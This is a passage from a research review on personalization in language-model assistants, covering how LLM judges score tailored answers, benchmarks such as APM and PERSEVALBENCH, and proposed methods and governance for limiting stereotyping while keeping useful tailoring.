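He and colleagues paired films with unrelated genres. In one case, a user who likes comedies asks about *Blade Runner 2049*, a sombre science-fiction film. Ordinary prompting produces a warning that a comedy fan may not find the film very funny. Setting λ = 3 produces a description of humorous exchanges among the film's androids and an actor's campy delivery. The description is more about comedy, but the warning is more useful to someone deciding whether to watch the film.

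In a separate test with multiple-choice science questions, steering at λ = 3 lowered accuracy by at most 4.6%, so steering doesn't seem to destroy a model's knowledge. That test can't show whether the film answers were accurate. The user study is good evidence that steering makes answers look more personal, but not that it produces a better match. In the test with tweets, a better match came at λ = −0.5.

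### What LLM judges reward

Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, tested whether an LLM judge would reward answers that only appeared personalized. They told Qwen3.5-27B to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about any user. The model answered 100 requests with this instruction and again without it. The judge scored the answers from 1 to 10.

| What the judge scored | Ordinary answers | Answers that pretend to know the user |
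|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 8.06 | 6.46 |
| Personalization, with no user information | 1.90 | 8.89 |
| Personalization, given a random persona | 0.81 | 1.78 |

The pretence lowered the quality score but greatly raised the personalization score. The increase was much smaller when the judge had a persona to check the answers against, but the score still more than doubled. (The average of 0.81 means that some answers scored below the stated minimum.) An instruction to write warmly also doubled the score, from 1.90 to 3.92, when the judge had no user information.

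General quality also affected the personalization scores. A much smaller Qwen model scored 16% to 30% lower than the large one, although neither received any information about the user.

Zhang and colleagues compared LLM judges with people on answers that drew on relevant facts about users. All five models rated the personalized answers more highly than the three human raters did. Several open-weight judges gave higher ratings when an answer named a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning". On a five-point scale, naming a fact changed people's ratings by only 0.03 points and GPT-5.4's by −0.07, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated such answers 0.39 points lower. So the bias isn't universal, and a judge can overcorrect for it. Models that named such facts more often in their own answers tended to reward them more as judges, though five models are too few to be sure of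 the pattern.

The strongest judge's ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.37. But the human raters' ratings correlated with each other at about 0.33, so no judge could have agreed closely with all of them.

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four LLM judges could predict which outputs had satisfied users who reviewed personalized research reports. None did better than a rule that always predicts satisfaction. The test was demanding because it matched each output that a user disliked with two that the same user liked, one of them in a very similar style. The rule would therefore be right two-thirds of the time.

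### Scoring against random preferences

Spohn and colleagues built the Arbitrary Preference Mapping benchmark (APM) so that models would gain nothing from pretending to personalize or from relying on stereotypes. It has ten traits that a user's messages can display, such as enthusiasm or anxiety, and ten styles that an answer can have, such as persuasive, casual or gentle. The benchmark randomly selects which style matters to users with each trait, and whether they like or dislike it. Anxious users might want gentle answers in one run, dislike them in the next, and care only about whether an answer is casual in a third.

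1. The benchmark draws a mapping C. The entry C_ji is 1 if users with trait i like style j, −1 if they dislike it, and 0 if they don't care.
2. A language model rewrites ordinary requests in the manner of a user with a certain trait. These become the user's history.
3. The assistant reads the history and answers a new request. It sees neither the trait nor the mapping.
4. A judge scores how strongly the answer shows each style. Calling these scores s_j, the reward is

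sum over all i and j of C_ji · a_i · s_j,

where a_i is 1 if the user has trait i, −1 if they have its opposite, and 0 otherwise.

The judge never has to decide whether an answer is personalized. It only has to rate, for example, how casual the answer is.

A model that ignores the user scores zero on average, and the proof is short. The model's answer, and therefore each s_j, has nothing to do with how the random draw turned out. When two quantities are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages. Each term in the sum therefore averages

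(average of C_ji) × (average of a_i · s_j) = 0 × (average of a_i · s_j) = 0.

This holds even if the judge is biased. Suppose it gives nearly every answer 8 out of 10 for gentleness. When gentleness matters to an anxious user, the user likes it in half of the draws, which adds 8 points, and dislikes it in the other half, which subtracts 8. A generic answer can still score well by chance under a single mapping, so Spohn and colleagues averaged their results over ten.

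Their theorem covers only models that ignore the user's history, but the same steps apply to models that rely on stereotypes. A model that notices a user's anxiety and assumes that anxious people want gentle answers responds to the user, but its assumption is independent of the draw, so it is wrong as often as it is right. To do better, a method must use feedback on other users to learn the current mapping, then recognize the trait in a new user's messages.

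The most successful method was *routing*, in which a small classifier reads the user's history and chooses one style instruction, such as "be persuasive", to put in the prompt. With Qwen3.5-27B and training on 4,000 simulated users, routing beat the generic answer for 64% of the users for whom there was a difference, a ratio of 1.79 wins per loss. The ratio rose to 2.21 with four earlier messages per user instead of two. It was 2.88 when the prompt included the user's true preference, so the main difficulty was working out what the user wanted.

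Retrieval, which finds similar users and shows the model what they liked, had ratios of only 1.16 and 1.17 in its two versions. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, routing reached 1.40 and retrieval had no effect. A method that compresses the user's history into a learned input for the model, which the team tried only on Llama, also had no effect.

All the methods lowered accuracy on the age questions of the Bias Benchmark for QA, where both models started at 93%. Most losses were between 2.5 and 7.2 percentage points, but routing with Qwen lost 14.1. Spohn and colleagues describe the differences as generally small, but a 14.1-point loss is hard to call small. Even a correct style instruction lowered accuracy by 6.4 points with Llama and 8.2 with Qwen, so wrong guesses about users can't be the only cause. The lower accuracy may reflect more stereotyped answers or just more mistakes of other kinds.

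APM leaves out the hardest part of the problem with real groups. In its standard version, all users with the same trait want the same thing, so a rule about the group is true of every member. The benchmark also does not reward using a real link between a trait and a preference. It can test whether a method learns from evidence, but not whether the method would exaggerate a real average difference.

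### Too much or too little

Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) tested in *PERSEVALBENCH* whether judges can tell too much personalization from too little. They used a language model to write 403 conversation histories, each with a new request and two answers. One answer uses the history properly, and the other contains a deliberate error. In one case, a user who had accepted only online options later says they prefer a mix of online and in-person. An answer can go wrong by ignoring the new preference or by sticking to the old one.

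The judges saw one answer at a time and labelled it as right, under-personalized or over-personalized. Two people did the same for 100 of the cases.

| | Under-personalization recognized | Over-personalization recognized | Good answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of two) | 94.4% | 56.3% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 11.0% |
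| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 1.0% |

Only 36 of the answers were under-personalized. The best judge in the table recognized 23 of them, and each person recognized 34. The difference is statistically significant. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 but withheld some results because of release restrictions, so the table may not include the best judge.

The judges often noticed that something was wrong with an answer but misjudged whether it was personalized too much or too little. In the full benchmark, they labelled 26.6% of under-personalized answers as over-personalized. A developer who trusted those labels would reduce tailoring where users needed more of it. Highlighting the relevant parts of the user's history helped only slightly, which suggests that the judges could find the facts but misjudged how much they should matter.

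People recognized only about half of the over-personalized answers, so human raters may also miss a caricature when they see it alone. Some of these misses may reflect reasonable disagreement with the benchmark. When people decided for themselves how much weight each fact deserved, they agreed with the benchmark's rules 86.3% of the time.

Judges picked the good answer in 89.0% of pairs when they saw both answers side by side. When they scored the answers separately, the good one got the higher score in only 63.0% of pairs, and most of the rest were ties.

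### What the judge knows about the user

A judge with no information about a user can't recognize an answer that suits that user in particular. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They took 1,000 requests from the logs of a large Chinese AI assistant, each with a user profile covering seven points, such as age, education and how the user tends to rate answers. Seven assistants answered with and without the profile, and a judge model trained on users' behaviour compared the two answers.

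The judge preferred the profile-free answer in 62.5% of comparisons when it didn't see the profile and in 54.8% when it did. Blind judging therefore undervalued tailoring, but even when the judge saw the profile, it slightly preferred answers written without it.

The judge might also favour tailored answers just because it has a profile to compare them with. Hong and colleagues tested this by giving it a scrambled profile, which removed 57% of the shift. They conclude that the match between user and profile matters, not the mere presence of profile text. But the other 43% of the shift, about 3 of the 7.7 percentage points, remained with the scrambled profile. The categories were broad, so a scrambled profile could still be partly right by chance, but some of the remaining shift was probably credit for the appearance of personalization.

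The average also combined very different results for different users. The judge preferred the tailored answer in 62.8% of comparisons for users whose profiles classed their feedback habits as expressive, but in only 39.5% for those classed as silent.

Length may explain part of the result. Most of the assistants wrote shorter answers when they had the profile, and those that shortened their answers more did worse in the comparison (a correlation of 0.96 across the seven). GPT-5.5 was the only one that didn't systematically shorten its answers, and the only one whose tailored answers won for all five types of feedback habit. If the judge simply prefers longer answers, that preference could be mistaken for a judgment about personalization.

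### When judges respond to content

Some judges track more than surface style. Hong and colleagues tested their judge on 800 pairs of answers for which they had evidence of the real user's preference. It agreed with the user 76.9% of the time without the user's profile and 81.9% with it, close to the 82.7% for human annotators. General-purpose models agreed with the user 55% to 65% of the time without the profile. The trained judge's gain came mostly from pairs whose answers differed in how well they suited the user's preferred style. When the team changed only the profile's content, the judge responded to its meaning.

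*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,830 pairs of answers to users' questions. In each pair, one answer covers points that mattered to the user and the other avoids them. The best reward model tested chose the intended answer 75.94% of the time on its strongest subject. Simple classifiers given only style features, such as function words, punctuation and sentence length, reached at most 65%. When another model paraphrased all the answers, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, so wording alone can't explain their choices.

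However, the content the reward models responded to may not have been personal. The models had no information about the user, so they could succeed only by giving higher scores to what would suit people in general. Ma and colleagues accept this, noting that personal wishes partly overlap with common ones. The intended answers were also somewhat better overall. Human raters gave them 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.30 to 4.55 for the others.

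A judge given the list of points that mattered to the user did far better, agreeing with human ratings on 97.5% of pairs. Feng and colleagues also report close agreement with experts (a weighted kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect) for a judge that knew the user's true intention and scored specific types of error. Language models can evidently apply a user's criteria well once they have them. But nobody has written such a list for an ordinary request to a commercial assistant, and one that a model infers from a profile may contain the stereotypes that the test should detect.

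A reward model's accuracy in choosing between answers also does not reliably predict how well it works in training. Ma and colleagues trained a small assistant with each of six reward models. The least accurate model produced the second-best assistant, and the rank correlation between accuracy and results was only 0.37.

### What a sound test must include

A sound test needs to separate knowledge of the user from the appearance of it. A model could answer each request four times: with no user context, with the user's own context, with another user's context, and with only an instruction to sound as if it knew the user. The people who made the requests would then compare the answers in pairs, without knowing which condition produced each one. They should choose the answer they prefer, not the one that seems more personal.

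Suppose users prefer an answer based on their own context to a generic one 60% of the time. If they also prefer an answer based on a stranger's context to the generic one 58% of the time, nearly all of the gain comes from something other than knowledge of them, such as warmth or length. If they prefer the answer based on a stranger's context only 45% of the time, the information about them is making a difference. When the context contains an identity cue, researchers should add a swap test and report results for each group, because an average can hide a loss for a small group.

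Some requests should require the assistant to use the context, and others should require it to ignore the context. Otherwise, an assistant that always tailors its answers, or never does, could get the highest score. The scoring of judges needs a similar safeguard. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, a judge that called every answer over-personalized would have rejected every good answer, yet it would have been credited with recognizing 67.7% of the errors. The best published result for judges that saw the full conversation history was 66.5%.

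Users' choices measure what they prefer, so researchers have to check separately whether an answer helped. They can verify the facts, look for useful options the answer left out, and find out what happened afterwards, such as whether the seventh-grader could solve a new problem or whether the jumper survived.

When an LLM judge must stand in for users, researchers should first check it against real users' choices and give it the users' own criteria. They should show it both answers together, at similar lengths, and repeat the comparison with the order reversed. Hong and colleagues found that reversing the order changed even their trained judge's verdict in 9.3% of comparisons.

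## How to limit tailoring without giving everyone the same answer

An assistant that ignored everything about its users could not exaggerate the differences between them, but it would also explain random variables to the mathematician and the seventh-grader in the same way. To keep the useful part of tailoring, a developer has to treat what a user has said differently from signs of who the user is. The *chain rule* of information theory separates the two:

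I(Y; S, G | X) = I(Y; S | X) + I(Y; G | X, S).

X is the request, Y is the answer, S is what the user has stated, and G is the user's group. The left side is the mutual information that a plain distinctiveness reward increases. The first term on the right is how much an observer can learn about the user's statements from the answer. The second is how much the observer can learn from the answer about the user's group if they already know those statements.

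The score for a single answer splits in the same way:

log [ p(y|x,s,g) / p(y|x) ] = log [ p(y|x,s) / p(y|x) ] + log [ p(y|x,s,g) / p(y|x,s) ].

Suppose, in the invented example, that 20% of generic answers contain a sports analogy. For users who have said nothing about sport, the rate is 30% in group A and 10% in group B. For users in either group who have asked for sports analogies, it is 90%. The reward for giving an analogy to a user who asked is log(0.9/0.2), or 1.50, all from the first term. For a user in group A who has not mentioned sport, it is log(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, all from the second. A plain distinctiveness reward weights both terms equally, so a developer who increases it to make answers follow requests also widens the gap between the two groups among users who have not mentioned sport.

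Researchers have built and tested some of the limits below, mainly to see whether answers suit users better. Others are only proposals.

### Turning down the whole context

The simplest way to limit tailoring is to lower the steering strength λ, which in MIPO means raising the KL penalty's weight β. When β is 10, λ is 0.1, and full training moves the 30% only to 31% and the 10% only to 9%.

A KL penalty can limit exaggeration but can't undo it, because a heavier penalty lowers λ but keeps it above zero. The role-play studies give some reason to think that the reference model's gap between groups is often already too wide. A heavy penalty also limits the tailoring that users want. At λ = 0.1, the rate for users who asked for analogies rises only from 90% to 93%, while at λ = 1 it would rise above 99%.

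Context Steering changes the word scores directly, so its λ can be set below zero to reduce the influence of the context. He et al. suggest doing this to get "more generic and unbiased answers". It helped in their test with tweets, but their bias experiments did not reduce the influence of an identity cue, so it is unclear how a negative λ affects stereotypes about the user.

### Aiming for the difference that people report

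A developer could also replace the maximum with a target equal to the difference between what the two groups want. Suppose researchers ask people whether they would like a sports analogy in this kind of answer, and 26% of group A and 14% of group B say yes. The model's rates of 30% and 10% then exaggerate a real difference, so calibrating the model means reducing the context's influence. At λ = −0.4, its rates become 26% and 13%. No single value of λ fits both groups exactly, because matching group A requires −0.37 and matching group B requires −0.47.

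He and colleagues also run their formula in reverse, which could help to find the right λ. Given a context and a text, they compute the λ that makes the model most likely to write that text. They used this to estimate how strongly a statement leans toward vegetarianism, for instance. A developer could apply it to answers that members of a group had chosen for themselves. If those answers contained analogies at the surveyed rates, the best-fitting λ would be about −0.43. Any context also makes text about its subject more likely, as when a user's mention of being bad at science makes all talk of science more likely, so the team subtracts the effect of the opposite statement.

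Calibration needs a lot of data. With 100 people from each group, the surveyed difference of 12 points has a margin of error of about 11 points. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take roughly 1,300 people per group, just to measure one feature of one kind of answer. Existing surveys mostly record people's opinions, not what they want from an assistant. A target would also have to specify both the direction and the size of each difference.

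Even the right rate doesn't show which members of a group want the analogy. If the model gave analogies to a random 26% of group A, it would match the wishes of 62% of the group. If it gave them to nobody, it would match 74%, but the other 26% would never get what they wanted. A calibrated rate is therefore a useful check against exaggeration, but it can't replace finding out what a person wants.

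Damping the whole context also weakens explicit requests. At λ = −0.4, users who asked for analogies would get them 68% of the time instead of 90%. They should get them regardless of the rate in their group.

### Separate strengths for statements and identity

The chain rule suggests a way around this problem, which is to give each term its own strength:

p\*(y) ∝ p(y|x,s,g) · [ p(y|x,s) / p(y|x) ]^λ_S · [ p(y|x,s,g) / p(y|x,s) ]^λ_G.

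Setting λ_G below zero penalizes only the second term. At λ_G = −1, the group has no effect and the model responds only to the user's statements.

| Setting | Group A, nothing stated | Group B, nothing stated | Either group, asked for analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people want | 26% | 14% | nearly 100% |
| Ordinary prompting | 30% | 10% | 90% |
| λ = 1 for everything | 42% | 5% | over 99% |
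| λ = −0.4 for everything | 26% | 13% | 68% |
| λ_S = 1, λ_G = −0.4 | 26% | 13% | over 99% |
| λ_S = 1, λ_G = −1 | 20% | 20% | over 99% |

To apply this while the model writes, a developer would need three sets of word scores: one with no context, one with the user's statements and one with everything. Context Steering already computes two of them. Fisher and colleagues measure how much a stored fact changes a model's uncertainty about its answer. The developer could use the same calculation to find requests where an identity cue has a large effect and a penalty is most needed.

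This penalty is still only a proposal, and it can fail when people's unstated needs correlate with their identity. Suppose 10% of an assistant's users are Muslim, and 80% of them want a weekly menu without pork, compared with 10% of other users. No one has mentioned this preference. If the model starts from the correct rates, setting λ_G to −1 gives every user the same 17% chance of a pork-free menu. Most of the Muslim users would then get a menu they can't use. The assistant could avoid this by asking users whether there is anything they don't eat, so that they state the need.

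The penalty can also miss a stereotype when the facts a user states already suggest their identity. Suppose a user who wants to know where to live in Chicago has mentioned a gospel choir and a degree from Howard University, a historically Black university. An observer can already guess from these facts that the user is probably Black, so the second term is close to zero and would stay there even if the model recommended only neighbourhoods with mostly Black residents. The experiment in *Alignment by Stereotyping* suggests that a list of someone's values can also reveal their group.

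Changing MIPO's training pairs would partly address this. When Nam and colleagues use another user's context to write the rejected answer, they choose that user at random. If they chose someone from the same group who had stated different things, the reward would become log [ p(y|x,s,g) / p(y|x,g) ]. The model would then get no reward for recommendations it makes to most Black users. But if most of a group asked for the same thing, such as analogies, the model would also get little reward for supplying it. Nam and colleagues also note that one other user is only a rough substitute for the average, and a small group has fewer users to choose from.

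Someone must also decide what counts as a statement. A name in a stored profile belongs with G, while "Keep in mind, I am Black" belongs with S, at least for the request it accompanies.

### Training on swapped cues

Developers can pursue the same goal through the training data. They would include each request twice, once from Emily and once from Lakisha, with the same stated needs, and penalize any difference between the model's two distributions of answers. If this worked perfectly, the second term would be zero, so the method has the same weaknesses as a penalty on that term.

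It also covers only the cues that the developers thought to swap. If Lakisha has mentioned her church and her neighbourhood, changing her name leaves those two clues in place. In some pairs, the answers should also differ. A model trained only on pairs with identical answers could learn that sex doesn't matter even when a user asks about the military draft. The training set would need examples of both kinds, like the benchmark that tests whether models can tell when to distinguish between groups.

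The closest experiment among the studies above is the preference training by Vijjini and colleagues, which worked almost as well without users' identities in the prompts as with them. Their bias score measures changes in accuracy and safety, so the experiment doesn't show whether the content of the answers became less stereotyped.

### Compressing what the model knows about a user

An *information bottleneck* limits how much information about a user can reach the part of the model that writes the answer. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, built one into a method called LatentPersonal.

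1. A small network reads between 1 and 16 of a user's past exchanges and compresses them into 16 numbers, with some random noise added.
2. These numbers set the strength of 16 adjustments to the weights in each adapted layer of the model. The adjustments themselves are the same for all users.
3. Training rewards the adjusted model for reproducing the right responses in four other exchanges with the same user. A KL penalty pulls the 16 numbers toward pure noise, so the network has an incentive to keep only information that improves those responses.

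A Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a word-overlap score of 0.161 without adaptation on HiCUPID, a benchmark of personalized conversations. LatentPersonal raised the score to 0.416 after a single exchange with the user. The best competing method reached 0.402, a difference within the margin of error. When Chen and colleagues removed the bottleneck penalty, LatentPersonal's score fell to 0.268. Describing each user with 4 numbers instead of 16 gave 0.417, and using 64 gave 0.396, so very little information about a user was enough.

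The evidence is weaker that the bottleneck helped by filtering out irrelevant details. Without the penalty, the method did worse than a version with no user numbers (0.355), and it did not improve with more exchanges. This looks more like a training problem than an effect of irrelevant details.

A bottleneck might even favour stereotypes. Telling two groups apart takes one bit, while recording how a person differs from their group takes many. If the group label helps to predict responses at all, a tight bottleneck could keep it and discard the individual differences. One result suggests that compression may lose individual detail. With 16 exchanges per user on another benchmark, PersonaMem, an LLM judge rated how well the content of answers fitted the user, and gave LatentPersonal 6.64 out of 10, compared with 7.66 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same exchanges. But with a Qwen model, LatentPersonal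 scored slightly higher than fine-tuning, 7.49 to 7.32, so the evidence is weak.

These comparisons measure word overlap and judged personalization, not stereotyping. To test for stereotypes, a researcher could train a classifier to guess users' groups from the 16 numbers, as Neplenbroek and colleagues did with models' internal activity. A developer could then penalize only information about the group, rather than all information about the user.

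### Learning from people's judgments of their own memories

Developers can also use users' judgments to decide when personal information should affect an answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which 87 people built memory profiles from their own ChatGPT histories and recent experiences, then compared pairs of answers to real requests they had made. In each pair, the same model (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5) wrote one answer with nine of the person's memories and one with none. The instructions for using the memories varied.

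| Instruction | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

People preferred the resulting answers less often the more the instructions encouraged tailoring. The team selected pairs in which memories had changed the answer substantially, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. Results also differed between models, which the averages don't show. With the middle instruction, people more often preferred Claude's answers with memories (48% to 37%) but preferred Gemini's answers without them (60% to 31%).

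Automatic judges chose answers with memories more often than people did. Among the pairs where people had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memories 45% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-5.2 as a judge and 81% for a public reward model that could see the memories. Training an assistant on either judge's scores would push it toward answers that users liked less often.

The team therefore trained its own reward model on people's choices. A language model scores each pair of answers on about a dozen features, and a simple statistical model learns how much weight to give each feature. The reward model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences of people whose choices it had not been trained on, close to the 73.9% of strong preferences that people themselves repeated three days later.

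The reward's advantage over simpler rules is smaller than it first appears. Always picking the answer written without memories would be right 55% of the time, but the published figures imply that always picking the more common choice for the model that wrote the answers would be right about 64% of the time. The two largest weights went to having more headings and being longer, so an assistant trained on this reward might learn to write long answers full of headings. The memory features still contributed, since accuracy fell to 67.0% without them.

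One of those features comes close to measuring stereotyping. It records how much an answer assumes about the user beyond what the request establishes, and it counted against an answer. However, the team told participants to leave out sensitive information, so the study can't show how people react when an assistant uses their religion or ethnic background. The team also hasn't used the reward to train an assistant yet.

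### What minorities lose when a model averages preferences

That reward model applies one set of weights to everyone. If most people like headings and a few hate them, it will favor headings for everyone. The limits that remove the effect of identity carry a similar risk, because the common answer they produce is closest to what the largest group would have received.

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) aims to protect minority preferences during training. It builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method. In GRPO, the model writes a batch of answers to a request, and training reinforces those that score above the batch's average.

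To illustrate the problem, they describe a majority whose answers earn an average reward of 0.8 and a minority whose answers earn 0.3. The minority may want highly technical answers, which the model writes badly. If the majority makes up four-fifths of users, the overall average is 0.7. An answer that earns 0.5 from a minority user is better than that user normally gets, but training discourages it because it is below the average. Personalized GRPO compares each reward with the long-run average for the user's own preference group, so it reinforces the same answer.

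This illustration assumes that a batch mixes users. In the paper's formulas, each batch belongs to one user, so ordinary GRPO already compares answers for the same user. The long-run average still helps there when every answer in a batch fails, because no answer is then above the batch's average and the model learns nothing from the batch under ordinary GRPO. If the model satisfies a minority user only 10% of the time, every answer fails in 43% of batches of eight.

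The team tested the method by having an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model predict which of four films a person watched next. The table shows its accuracy and the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Variational Preference Learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| Personalized GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
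| Personalized GRPO with random groups | 72.0% | 18.4 points |

Variational Preference Learning, an earlier method that infers users' preferences as hidden variables, had nearly the best average but by far the widest gap among the methods with real groups. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed that gap. The size of the improvement from Personalized GRPO is uncertain, because elsewhere Wang and colleagues report 63.8% for GRPO and 65.8% for their method in what seems to be the same comparison.

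The method needs to know which group each user belongs to, and its advantage disappeared when the groups were random. For the film data, the team formed the groups from users' age, gender and occupation, and the prompt described each user in those terms, such as a man aged 25 to 34 who works as a programmer. This conflicts with the limits on identity, since protecting a demographic minority this way requires using the information those limits suppress. The test also can't detect stereotyping, because a model that relies on a cliché about what programmers watch gets credit whenever the cliché is right.

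Grouping users by behaviour would ease the conflict. On a music dataset, the team grouped people by listening history, and the Qwen model's word-overlap score rose from 0.434 with GRPO to 0.465. Developers could also keep demographic data out of the prompt and use it only to check how well the model serves each group. Wang and colleagues recommend such checks before deployment.

### Letting users decide what an assistant stores and uses

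Only users know which needs they have left unstated and which uses of a fact they would accept. They could control what an assistant stores, what it uses for a particular request, and how it classifies them. Wang and colleagues recommend letting people see their assigned group, change it and opt out. Participants in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study could edit their profiles, and the paper warns against treating a predicted preference as consent to collect or keep someone's information.

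Such controls don't cover everything that reveals identity. If Priya deletes a note about her heritage, her name still suggests it, and Neplenbroek and colleagues found that conversation topics can too. Users also can't correct omissions they don't notice.

User controls also take effort. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, point out that minority communities may need more personalization than others and could end up doing most of the work of adapting these systems. Learning preferences from behaviour would spare them this work, but Kirk and colleagues consider profiling more likely when a system infers traits than when users state them. A reasonable compromise may be for the assistant to ask one short question when the user's reply would change its answer. Neither the recommendations nor the memory study measured whether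 user controls reduce stereotyping.

### Who sets the limits

Kirk and colleagues, writing in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, propose three layers of limits, in which no layer may permit what a higher one forbids. The top layer is the law, which rules out some things for everyone, such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company or developer community sets its own limits. One might let users create a model with far-right or far-left views, while another might allow only centrist positions. Users decide whatever remains, such as the reading level, the style and what the assistant remembers.

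This scheme works best for things users ask for. If someone wants a rude assistant and nobody else suffers, there is a good case for letting them have one, and Kirk and colleagues suggest that John Stuart Mill's harm principle would support it. Stereotyping is different because the user usually hasn't asked for it and may not notice it. Kirk and colleagues list it among the risks to individuals, under "essentialism and profiling", meaning simplified assumptions about people and sorting them into categories without their consent.

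Many countries prohibit discrimination in housing, credit and employment, which covers some of the most serious cases. Laws rarely address whether Priya gets a recipe for dal or whether an explanation of Newton's second law involves a police officer. Companies mostly make those decisions, and they have a commercial reason to make their assistants seem personal. Kirk and colleagues expected personalization to become an important way for competing providers to stand out.

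OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that set limits of the second kind. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then instructions from users. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar order. Businesses can adjust Claude's behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust it within the limits that businesses set. Claude should also refuse to help a business discriminate illegally against its users, even if the business instructs it to.

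An order of authority settles whose instruction prevails, but stereotyping often arises when nobody has given an instruction. The company still has to choose how strongly an identity cue may affect an answer, and outsiders can judge that choice only if the company publishes measurements. OpenAI's name-swap test is one such measurement. If a company extended the test beyond male and female names and also reported how often answers follow users' explicit requests, outsiders could tell whether it had reduced stereotyping or just made its assistant less responsive to everyone.
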